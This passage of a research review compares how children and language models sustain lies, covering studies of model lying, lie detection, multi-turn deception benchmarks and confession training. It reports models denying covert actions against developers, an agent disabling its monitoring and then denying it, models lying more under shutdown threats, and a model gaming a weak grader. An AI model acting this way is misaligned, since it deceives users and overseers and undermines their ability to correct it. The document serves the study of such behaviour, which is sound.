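A model can also avoid contradictions without having a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never picks a number but always gives an answer compatible with all its previous ones. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host, so they couldn't have noticed the difference. A liar could work the same way, by checking each new answer against the transcript instead of deciding the whole story in advance.

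But the checking has to be very reliable. In the simulation, a host that took account of its earlier answers on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games. Each answer also adds one more thing to check. Huang and colleagues had models pick one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average, and GPT-4o mini after 41. GPT-4o completed 13.5 percent of its games without a contradiction.

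Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their own comparison suggests otherwise. Even when they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had picked and gave it the correct order of the objects by weight, size and so on, it completed only 27.5 percent of games. Most of its failures must therefore have had another cause, such as poor comparisons between objects.

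Once a model has written down its choice, researchers can test whether the model denies that choice. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models pick an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and state their choice in a separate field on every turn. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that answers "no" in every copy has denied the object it picked.

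GPT-4o never did this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B almost never did it until the researchers told them that losing the game meant immediate shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash then denied every object in 27 percent of games, and Qwen3-235B did so in 42 percent. These denials look more like lies than ChatGPT's made-up numbers do, because the earlier choice was in the text. But the models filled in the field again before each answer, so they could have cheated by switching from an apple to a pear and then truthfully denied having an apple.

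### Old information that intrudes

A child who changes her story may forget the first version, but a language model still has every version in its context window and has to use the right one. This difficulty resembles what psychologists call proactive interference, in which something learned earlier gets in the way of something learned later.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with lists that repeatedly gave new values for the same 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat". At the end, the model had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, in GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other model families. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category, although models increasingly invented values when the lists were very long.

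Accuracy depended more on how many categories a model had to track than on the length of the text. With the list held at the same length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to track two categories, but was right less than 5 percent of the time when it had to track all 46. Models with longer context windows did no better, though larger models did. Telling a model to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly, whereas people benefit from such instructions.

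In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used similar lists with 39 models and compared recall of the first and latest values. With 300 values per category, the models gave the first value correctly 25 percent of the time and the latest only 3 percent. Over the whole range of lengths, every model recalled the first value better than the latest, the reverse of what psychologists usually find in people. The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 ranked first for recalling first values but 35th for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well at both.

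If the same thing happened with lies, a model that read the truth at the start of a conversation and later gave a false version might slip back to the truth. But a simple lie involves only two versions, and with three values per category the models averaged 94 percent on both questions. Interference is therefore more likely to expose a story that has changed many times than a simple denial.

Newer models also resist interference better. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models 36 lists in which a value had changed 256 times. GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of them, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. Models from 2026 still did poorly on a harder test. After reading a log of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran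 out of space on nine of the 22 it missed. Both models got all 40 right when given the final state directly. But following thousands of moves that depend on one another takes a lot of calculation, so this result is weaker evidence of interference than the errors on simple lists.

To test whether smaller models had lost the right value, Guo and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from a model's internal activity. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 percent, compared with at most about 6 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels as a check. The model had the right information but didn't use it. Shifting the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text) towards the current value corrected most of these errors when the researchers asked for that value directly.

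Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models of up to 14 billion weights. The models had to judge whether each item in a sequence matched the one a fixed number of places back. When they missed a match, their attention had usually found the right item, but competing items distorted the answer. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively inhibiting outdated entries. Apparent forgetting in a model is therefore often closer to a failure of inhibition.

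### Separating lies from mistakes

A false answer alone doesn't show that a model is holding back the truth, because it may never have learned the truth. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a test that separates lying from being wrong. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also ask about the fact in a situation that pressures the model to answer falsely. If that answer contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie, even if the belief is wrong, but they don't count evasive answers as lies.

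*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reproduces one of these situations. The model is instructed to act as a customer service representative for Apple and protect the company's image. A customer then asks whether third-party investigations linked Apple to forced labour, and insists on a yes-or-no answer.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such examples. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of them, GPT-4o in 45 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Later models can do much better. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives GPT-OSS 120B an honesty score of 88 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the other models tested.

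The benchmark gives better evidence that a model said something it "knew" to be false than that it meant to deceive. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the situations and didn't check for it separately. A model that denies the link to forced labour might be trying to fool the customer or just playing the part its instructions gave it. The automatic scoring also disagreed with human labels in about 14 percent of the cases the researchers checked.

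MASK measures how readily a model lies, not how well. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no significant correlation. With only 12 models, a correlation would need to be about 0.58 or higher to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Whether a model has to hold back the truth

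The experiments with adults suggest that the truth usually comes to mind first when someone asks a direct question. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They told the models to lie when asked questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and translated the models' internal activity at each stage into the words it corresponded to most strongly. While Llama processed the formatting markers between the question and its answer, these words included possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The researchers call this rehearsal, and it resembles the construction step in Walczyk's model.

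The researchers then switched off some of the model's processing at those markers, which often made it tell the truth. Llama also has 1,024 attention heads, small units that each draw on earlier text in a different way. Switching off 12 of them reduced its false answers to about its error rate on such questions when it isn't lying. The researchers didn't find the model using the markers in the same way when it told the truth, so lying seems to take extra processing.

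This doesn't establish that the model normally suppresses a true answer. Huan and colleagues found that some of the processing at these markers draws on the word "lie" in the instructions. Disabling that processing may therefore make the model answer as if nobody had asked it to lie. A child who didn't hear the instruction to lie would also tell the truth, but we would learn nothing about her inhibitory control from that.

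Other studies of internal activity leave the same question open. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer "true" or "false". The predictions worked from the middle layers onwards whether or not the models were instructed to deceive, and the paper concludes that the models keep the factual information and that later layers reverse the answer. But with only two possible answers, the lie is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects one can be used to infer the other. It would be more informative to find the true answer in a model that was about to give one of several possible false ones.

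*Representations in Motion* (2026) compared honest answers, successful lies and failed lies, in which a model told to lie gave the true answer anyway. A classifier using the model's internal activity could identify the type of answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Failed lies resembled successful ones along one internal dimension and honest answers along another. This fits with the model having registered the instruction to lie but not carried it out, much as a child can mean to say "I don't know" but blurt out "a red dog".

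Researchers can also measure how much a model writes before it answers, somewhat as psychologists time people's responses. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models produced more reasoning when told to lie. The extra text may reflect the effort of overcoming a tendency to be honest. But the models used some of it to check that their chosen answer was false, and some to consider whether the instruction to lie was a safety test, which has nothing to do with suppressing the truth.

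In the Google DeepMind study *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. Reasoning before answering made several families of models more honest. The reasoning text often predicted the final choice poorly, so the models weren't simply following an argument for honesty. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are a more stable default that models tend to return to as they generate more text. They contrast this with people, who in some experiments become less honest when they have time to think, although the die-rolling experiments found the opposite.

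If models do have an honest default, it may be largely a product of their training to be helpful, honest and harmless, so it need not resemble a child's memory of a toy. It could be strong in one model and weak in another, or depend on the role a model is playing. Researchers can also change it by adjusting a model's internal activity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK from 54 to 81 percent. The model could evidently have answered honestly in many of the cases where it would otherwise have lied.

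### Stroop tests on models

In *CogBattery*, language models took a text version of the Stroop test with colour words. Their accuracy fell from 93 percent when the word and the colour matched to 56 percent when they conflicted, while people's fell from 98 to 93 percent. In the conflicting cases, the models answered with the word itself 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Models with at least 27 billion weights did so only about 9 percentage points more often than people.

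The same models had no trouble withholding a response. In a go/no-go task, which requires a response to some items and none to others, the nine largest models never responded when they shouldn't have, while people did so 21 percent of the time. This fits the distinction in the studies of toddlers between withholding a response and giving a different one instead. But people find go/no-go tasks hard largely because they have to react quickly, and a text version has no such time pressure.

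Tests with pictures give similar results but are harder to interpret. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested six vision language models on pictures of 100 colour words, 90 of them in a conflicting colour. Most did much worse when word and colour conflicted. But the question was "What color is the word in this image?", which could also mean the colour the word names. More specific wording changed the size of the effect in Qwen2-VL-7B but didn't remove it, so ambiguity explains only part of the problem.

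*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) comes closer to the children's day–night task, because its prompts give a familiar word a new meaning. The usual meaning interfered in 95 percent of cases in OLMo-1B and 71 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Both models are very small by current standards, and the *CogBattery* results suggest that larger ones would do better. None of these experiments measured lying, so they can't show whether a model that resists the wrong word is also better at withholding the truth.

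### Keeping a word secret

Telling a model not to mention something puts it in the context window, where it can influence everything the model writes. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, using 5,000 prompts that forbid a model to mention a concept. The concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and the effect was stronger after distracting passages that were long or related in meaning. Repetitive text helped the model suppress the concept.

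*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a more moderate result. A concept that a model was told to suppress was easier to detect in its internal activity than one that never came up, but usually harder to detect than one it was free to mention. The instruction therefore seems to have some effect without removing the concept. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) examines how such instructions affect a model's writing, using single words as secrets, and describes the resulting leaks as involuntary. A child who names a toy she claims not to have seen makes a similar mistake, although a model can also leak a secret through its choice of theme or related words.

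Developers can train the secret into a model's weights instead of stating it in the prompt. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models that researchers trained to keep secrets, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Unlike a word that a chat model picks for hangman, such a secret is available in every conversation without private notes. Auditors could still uncover the secrets more often with special techniques, some of which used only the model's answers and others its internal activity.

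## How well AI systems keep up a falsehood over many turns

A model that gives one false answer has told only an initial lie. Whether it could keep deceiving someone for an hour depends on how often it slips and how many questions that person asks.

### Small risks over many questions

Even if the chance of a slip on each question is small, it adds up over many questions, for a model as for a child. If a lie survives each follow-up question with probability p, and the answers are independent, it survives n questions with probability pⁿ.

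| Chance of surviving each question | 5 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 77 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99.5 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |

A model's answers are unlikely to be independent either, partly because some lies are easier to keep up than others. If half of a model's lies never fail and the other half survive each question 90 percent of the time, then on average 95 percent survive the first question and 56 percent survive 20 questions. If every lie instead had a 95 percent chance of surviving each question, only 36 percent would survive 20. Answers also affect one another within a conversation. Rereading its false answers should make a model more consistent, but once it has revealed the truth, that is in its context window too and may lead to further slips.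 A listener who notices something odd will also ask harder questions.

The risk of contradiction may grow as a story gets longer, because each new claim has to fit all the earlier ones. A story of n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 5 claims make 10 pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, a story of 20 claims would have no conflicts 83 percent of the time, and a story of 100 claims less than 1 percent of the time.

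This overstates the danger because most pairs of claims are unrelated, but it also leaves out some of the danger, because three claims can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose someone says they left at six, drove for two hours and arrived at seven. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Repeating a bare denial adds no new claims.

A lapse doesn't always produce a contradiction. The forgetful host in Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulation would have ignored its earlier answers at least once in roughly a quarter of six-turn games, but it contradicted itself in only about half that many, because an answer given without regard to the earlier ones may still be consistent with them.

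Huang and colleagues' object-guessing game gives some idea of how often a real model slips. GPT-4o got through all 250 questions 13.5 percent of the time. If the risk was the same at each question, it had a 99.2 percent chance of getting through each one, and about an 85 percent chance of getting through 20. But GPT-4o had nothing to hide in this game, and it is now an old model.

### Asking again after a lie

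Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) did some of the earliest work on what models do after lying in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They told GPT-3.5 to give false answers to questions that it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. Then they asked one of 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?" GPT-3.5 stood by its lie more than 80 percent of the time, and more than 90 percent of the time when the instructions showed it how to reason privately before answering.

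These figures are for single questions. The researchers reset the conversation to the original lie before each follow-up, so GPT-3.5 never had to answer two in a row. Even if it kept up the lie on each question 90 percent of the time, it would keep it up through all 14 only 23 percent of the time, assuming its answers were independent.

The follow-up questions were also easy. None of the 14 required GPT-3.5 to add anything to its false story, and 12 called for a "yes" from a model standing by its lie, so a model that said "yes" to everything would have scored 86 percent. Toddlers' answers about peeking are hard to interpret for the same reason. A habit of saying "yes" can't fully explain GPT-3.5's answers, though, because it also never admitted lying when the researchers asked "Did you just lie?"

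One example in the instructions shows what a harder question would involve. A speaker has claimed that Madrid is the capital of France, and someone asks which famous attractions are in the French capital. The speaker reasons privately that it has to be consistent, so it names the Prado Museum and the Royal Palace. It then has to deny that Montmartre is in the capital.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that a model can learn to lie without learning to keep the lie up. They trained one copy of GPT-3, an earlier model, on single false answers, and it stood by its lies 47 percent of the time. They trained another copy on false answers followed by a question such as "Are you sure?" and a reply that stood by the lie, and it stood by its lies every time. As in children, telling a lie and maintaining it are separate skills, although the model learned the second from only a few extra lines in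 the training examples.

In a less formal test, the researchers had longer conversations with GPT-3.5 after it had lied and reaffirmed the lie. When they asked three or four unrelated questions and then repeated the original one, it sometimes gave the true answer, unless it could reason privately first. It often told the truth after discussing the ethics of lying, or after the user told it that it could stop lying. The last result may show obedience more than a failure to keep up the lie, since GPT-3.5 was lying only because someone had told it to. It never admitted in these conversations that it had lied. It could often give a reasonable explanation for the inconsistency, so a user who didn't know the truth would have seen two different answers and perhaps an excuse.

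GPT-3.5 also had trouble confining its lies to one topic. When the researchers told it to lie only about a particular topic, it answered 72 percent of questions on that topic wrongly. It also gave wrong answers to 27 percent of questions on other topics, compared with 9 percent when they told it to be honest. A person hiding one fact would normally tell the truth about everything else, because needless lies give a listener more chances to catch her.

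This spillover helps to explain why Pacchiardi and colleagues could detect lies without finding any contradiction. After a suspicious answer, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to its subject. Some were about lying, some were about simple facts, and others were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They then used a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of a lie from the answers. This method separated GPT-3.5's instructed lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, even on new topics.

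The method worked less well when the model was playing a role and lied to achieve a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. Given one lie and one honest answer, the detector rated the lie as more suspicious 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version that used only the factual questions was right 53 percent of the time, because a model playing a salesman who lies about a battery has no reason to lie about unrelated facts, such as where Venezuela is. The detector's scores also correlated closely with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers (r = 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the questions). The detector therefore largely measured how ready the model was to keep lying, and it could miss a model that lied once and then stopped.

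GPT-3.5 lied because the researchers told it to. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, questioned models that had secretly acted against their developers' wishes during a task. OpenAI's o1 often kept denying what it had done when the researchers asked again, whereas other models were more likely to admit it. Apollo's test is much closer to the peeking experiments, since nobody had told the model to deny what it had done. But a denial involves few invented details, so the questioning didn't test whether the model could keep a complicated falsehood consistent.

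Similar denials happen outside tests. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring system from a program and then told the user it hadn't (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A single denial doesn't show that an agent can keep up a lie over many turns.

### Fourteen tasks for a supervisor

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, studied much longer interactions by having language models play all the roles. One model, the performer, acted as a consultant to a start-up and had to complete 14 tasks in order, from analysing the market to planning the launch. Later tasks built on earlier ones, so a figure invented in the third task could cause problems in the tenth. A second model, the supervisor, commented on each attempt and could send it back twice. It also rated its trust in the performer from −1 to 1.

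Before each task there was a 50 percent chance of an event that put pressure on the performer. For example, the sales team might want bold claims about a product while the compliance team wanted cautious ones. Each event came in four versions, from a mild disagreement to a crisis that threatened the company's income.

After the last task, a third model, the auditor, reviewed every round with access to the full history. It looked for invented information, concealment and deliberate vagueness, and was supposed to flag a round only if the performer plausibly meant to mislead someone to gain an advantage. Xu and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with each of 11 models.

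| Performer | Rounds flagged as deceptive (percent) | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34 | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65 | −0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79 | −0.90 |

The percentages depend heavily on the scenario. When the researchers changed the scenario from a start-up to planning a student programming event, GPT-4o's rate rose from 64 to 89 percent and o4-mini's from 31 to 56 percent.

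They also depend on what the auditor counts as deception. It was instructed to treat outside information as invented if the performer presented it as the company's own, but a careless model might do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Three human experts labelled 155 rounds, and the auditor's agreement with them was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement about which rounds look deceptive, but the experts couldn't observe a model's intentions any better than the auditor could.

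Xu and colleagues tested how pressure affected two models. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21 percent under low pressure to 36, 38 and then 48 percent under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 46 to 58 and 65 percent, then fell to 51 percent at the critical level. They noticed that GPT-4o tended to respond to the worst crises by stating the need for reliable evidence, which might explain the fall. But GPT-4o's standard errors are so large (11 percentage points at the high level and 14 at the critical level) that both the fall and the earlier rise could easily be due to chance.

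Models that needed more rounds to finish the 14 tasks had higher rates of deception (r = 0.72), but the cause is unclear. The rate is the share of rounds that involved deception, so extra rounds don't raise it automatically. The supervisor rejected work it considered dishonest, so deception could have made the interactions longer. Alternatively, weaker models could have both needed more attempts and fabricated more. A correlation across 11 models doesn't show whether any one of them becomes more deceptive as an interaction goes on.

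For that, Xu and colleagues rely on individual cases, which they call chains of deception. In one, Qwen3-235B cited documents from earlier rounds without mentioning where they came from, and the supervisor approved the work. In the next round, Qwen3-235B reported that 33 percent of customers who left did so for a particular reason, and cited a document that contained no such figure. In another case, the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round whenever it cited an earlier document. Two rounds later, the model wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" for tracing its sources, then cited an earlier document in the same way as before.

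Xu and colleagues see an intention to mislead in the second case, but the claim could also be a stock phrase that the model produced without checking its work. Either way, it is a poor example of keeping up a lie, because the same reply contained the evidence against the claim.

For four models, the researchers compared the auditor's usual judgments, which were based on the whole history, with judgments it made from single rounds. The auditor reported deception more often when it saw the whole history, by 7 percentage points on average and by 13 for GPT-4o. Some falsehoods can be detected only by comparing them with an earlier statement, but a longer record also contains more innocent discrepancies that an auditor could mistake for deception.

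LH-Deception therefore measures how often models deceive, not how well they maintain a particular lie. The auditor treats contradictions between rounds as evidence of deception. Unless the company's files exposed the lie, a model that invented a figure and used it consistently for ten tasks could score as less deceptive than one that invented the same figure and later changed it.

The trust ratings come closer to measuring success. The auditor flagged twice as many of o3's rounds as Claude Sonnet 4's, yet the supervisor trusted o3 more. Perhaps o3 hid its falsehoods better, but the supervisor was also much more satisfied with o3's work (0.62 against 0.38), which may explain the higher trust. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow specific false claims and record whether the supervisor ever challenged them.

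### Misleading a trusting listener

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener. In one of their four tasks, a model plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. In the other three, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over some books, hats and balls. Another model plays the listener, and conversations last up to ten turns.

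Four of their measures come from earlier work. A judge model counts the deceptive statements, rates how deceptive each one is, or counts the false ones, and a fourth measure adds up how much the listener's beliefs change. None of these captures whether the listener ends up misinformed. The researchers therefore added belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (distance of final beliefs from the truth − distance of initial beliefs from the truth) ÷ number of statements by the speaker

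Suppose the buyer starts out undecided about all five features of the house, with a belief of 0.5 in each, so her beliefs are a total of 2.5 from the truth. The seller tells her falsely that the house is large and quiet, and truthfully that it has a garage. If she believes all of it, she is wrong by 1 on two features, right about one and undecided about two, for a total distance of 3. If the seller made five statements, the score is (3 − 2.5) ÷ 5 = 0.1. An honest seller would get a negative score, because the buyer would end up closer to the truth.

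The new measure matched people's judgments of deceptiveness best, with a correlation of 0.79 across the four tasks. The measure of total belief change reached 0.74, and the others ranged from 0.58 to 0.67. People rated only 60 conversations, so the gap between the top two may be due to chance.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26 percent of turns without being told to, and that models trained with human feedback had a deception rate of 43 percent. These figures seem to come from different measures, so they don't show that such training raised the rate from 26 to 43 percent. The 26 percent matches the average share of statements that the judge called deceptive. The 43 percent is much closer to the trained models' average belief misalignment score of about 0.41, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and which doesn't measure the share of statements that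 were lies.

Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Further training to follow instructions raised Llama-3.1-70B's score for the house from 0.20 to 0.67 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score for nutrition advice from 0.44 to 0.13. The researchers suggest that this kind of training discourages falsehoods when accuracy is part of the job but can encourage them when they help close a sale.

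The researchers then tried to train deception out of Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model practise selling the house and rewarded it for leaving the buyer with accurate beliefs. Its deception score fell to 0.11, 77.6 percent below the standard instruction-trained version's 0.49. Its task success score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced deception less, to 0.25, but left task success almost unchanged at 0.52.

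The researchers trained and tested the model on the same task with the same measure, so the result doesn't show that it would be more honest about anything other than houses. The result also doesn't show whether the model could keep up a lie. The buyer had no reason to suspect deception, and the measure covers only her final beliefs. A seller who called the neighbourhood quiet in the second turn and noisy in the sixth might score well, because the buyer could still end up with the right belief. There were also only five facts to discuss, so only ten pairs of claims could conflict.

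In social deduction games, the listeners are more suspicious. Some players have a secret role, such as an impostor, and the others question them and vote on whom to remove. *Lies We Can See* measures whether the impostor wins, which is only an indirect sign of consistency. An impostor can win by saying very little or because the other players accuse someone else, and it can lose a vote without ever contradicting itself. A better measure would compare the impostor's statements with one another and with what the other players had seen. It would also need to check innocent players' statements in the same way, since models contradict themselves even when they have nothing to hide.

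### Training models to confess

A developer can train a model to admit what it did instead of waiting for it to contradict itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user and then writes a separate report. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A second model scores the report for honesty alone. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the original answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

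In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after its opening sentence, which has 11 words. The label might satisfy a careless grader, but the model reports in its confession that it didn't meet the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of breaches it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if it broke them half the time, and 44 percent if it broke them one time in ten. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, for example when the model failed to detect its own mistake.

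OpenAI argues that the method works because a truthful report is usually easier to produce than an invented one that is consistent enough to pass the judge. To test how far this holds with a poor judge, the researchers trained a model with weak graders for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the answer grader, and its answers became less accurate while appearing to improve. Its confessions, however, became more honest, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of its breaches.

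This supports the idea that honesty can be the easier strategy, at least when the model has to account for an answer it has just given. The advantage could shrink in a model that is better at inventing consistent stories. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Confession training changes what a model reveals without changing its ability to hide things. Similarly, children who confess in peeking experiments may still have been able to keep up the lie.

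A confession doesn't necessarily end the original deception. The developer's software requests it separately, and the method doesn't make the model correct what it told the user. A model could admit a falsehood in every confession and still repeat it to the user for the rest of the conversation, so the deception would end only if someone read the confessions and acted on them.

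## Whether an AI would need the same capacities as a child

The research on children bears on AI only if keeping up a lie makes similar demands on both. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. To sustain a lie, a speaker has to keep track of the truth, the false story and what the listener believes, and has to keep the truth out of her answers.
2. These demands come from the task of deceiving someone who asks questions, not from the way a child's brain works.
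3. Any system that sustains a lie must therefore meet them somehow.
4. A system that can't meet them will become inconsistent under questioning.

If all four are true, a system that keeps a lie consistent through hard questioning must have these capacities in some form. An inconsistent system may still have them, because honest children and honest models contradict themselves too.

### What a sustained lie requires of any speaker

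By definition, a liar has to believe that what she says is false. Keeping the lie going takes more. After each new answer, there must still be a plausible state of affairs that fits everything the listener knows and makes all the speaker's answers true. (Merely possible isn't enough. An innocent child could name a hidden red dog by luck, but few adults would believe it.)

A speaker can keep a false story consistent by rereading what they have already said, without deciding on a complete story. Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulated host never picked a number, but it avoided contradictions by checking each answer against its earlier ones.

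A deceiver's answers also have to depend on its beliefs about the facts and the listener. The Alignment Forum post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* gives the example of a model that always says the sky is green because of its training. This model isn't strategically deceptive, because it would say the same thing whatever it believed about the sky or the person asking. The post concludes that a strategic deceiver needs at least some theory of mind, because it acts on beliefs about what other people think and how they will react.

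### Four speakers who avoid part of the work

Suppose a garage owner wants to sell a car that has been through a flood, and a buyer asks the owner's salesman about it.

The owner could tell the salesman that the car has never been near water. A salesman who believes this has no truth to hold back and only one story to remember. He isn't lying when he repeats it, though the buyer ends up just as misled. But he can't protect the falsehood, because he doesn't know what to hide. If the buyer asks to see under the carpet, he will lift it and they will both find the rust.

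Something similar may happen in language models. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs in that role, in which case contradicting its usual answer isn't a lie. The paper also describes models that chose a wrong answer because it was marked with a star, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the process that produces the explanation has no access to the star's influence, the model is making up a reason rather than concealing the real one. The researchers didn't test whether this happens inside the model. If it does, a model could mislead someone for a whole conversation without holding back the truth.

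A salesman who hides that a car was flooded by answering every question with "I don't know" is lying, though he doesn't have to construct a story, remember what he said or think about the buyer. But he won't convince her of anything or sell any cars. To make a sale, he has to answer most questions and claim ignorance only about the flood. He then has to work out which questions touch on the flood, and whether "Why is the carpet new?" is one of them, so he has to keep track of the truth and what the buyer knows. His selective ignorance may also make her suspicious.

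In the start-up simulation by Xu and colleagues, models mostly made things up rather than leaving things out or avoiding a direct answer. In the two models examined more closely, evasion became more common when the scenario left out key facts. DeepSeek V3 was among the models that evaded relatively often, and the supervisor trusted it very little. But it also deceived in about four-fifths of all rounds, so it isn't clear that evasion caused the low trust.

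The owner could instead write a script. The salesman then needs almost no memory and no understanding of the buyer, because the owner has done that work in advance. A script for 20 questions needs only 20 lines if each answer makes sense whatever came before it. But if the right answer depends on what the buyer has already asked, the owner has to prepare for 6,840 possible sequences of just three questions (20 × 19 × 18). The buyer can also always ask a question the owner didn't think of.

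A language model's private notes are a script that it writes for itself and can revise as it goes along, which makes them far more useful than a salesman's fixed script. A person or a stronger model could also write the script. A weak model might then keep up a lie that it could never have constructed itself, so testing the weak model alone wouldn't show what the two could do together.

Finally, a salesman may have said "never been wet" so often that it comes to mind before the truth does, so he no longer has to hold the truth back. Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, tested the effect of such practice by varying how often 42 people lied in the Sheffield lie test. One group lied on 75 percent of the training trials and a control group on half. According to *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, lying became harder during training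 for people who mostly told the truth than for people who mostly lied. That paper adds that other experiments conflict with this result, and that no study had found lies to be faster than truths. The study that Suchotzki and colleagues excluded is an exception, but "no" had become the routine answer in that study. Practice may therefore reduce the need for inhibitory control without removing it.

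The well-practised salesman still has to think when the buyer asks why the carpet is new. He may also say "never been wet" to the mechanic who pumped the water out, because an automatic answer doesn't change with the listener. Training is an easier shortcut for a model than for a person, since a developer can train the model on thousands of different questions. Given enough examples, a model may learn to adapt its lies to new questions, as Pacchiardi and colleagues' second copy of GPT-3 learned to stand by its lies. A model that can do this has acquired some of the capacities that training was supposed to make unnecessary.

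### Which demands come from the task

The hangman proof by Baldelli and colleagues is the best evidence that some of the demands come from the task. It shows that any system, however it works inside, needs private state to reliably keep a secret word that could have been one of several. A child meets this requirement without effort because nobody else can read her thoughts.

The task requires the speaker to keep the truth out of her answers, but she needs inhibitory control only if she has an urge to say it. A simple program that prints "no" whenever someone types "flood" withholds the truth without inhibiting anything. *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* cites a meta-analysis of brain imaging in which the regions active during lying largely overlapped with those used for executive functions, especially working memory and response inhibition. That is evidence about how people lie, but it can't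 show that every liar has to do it the same way.

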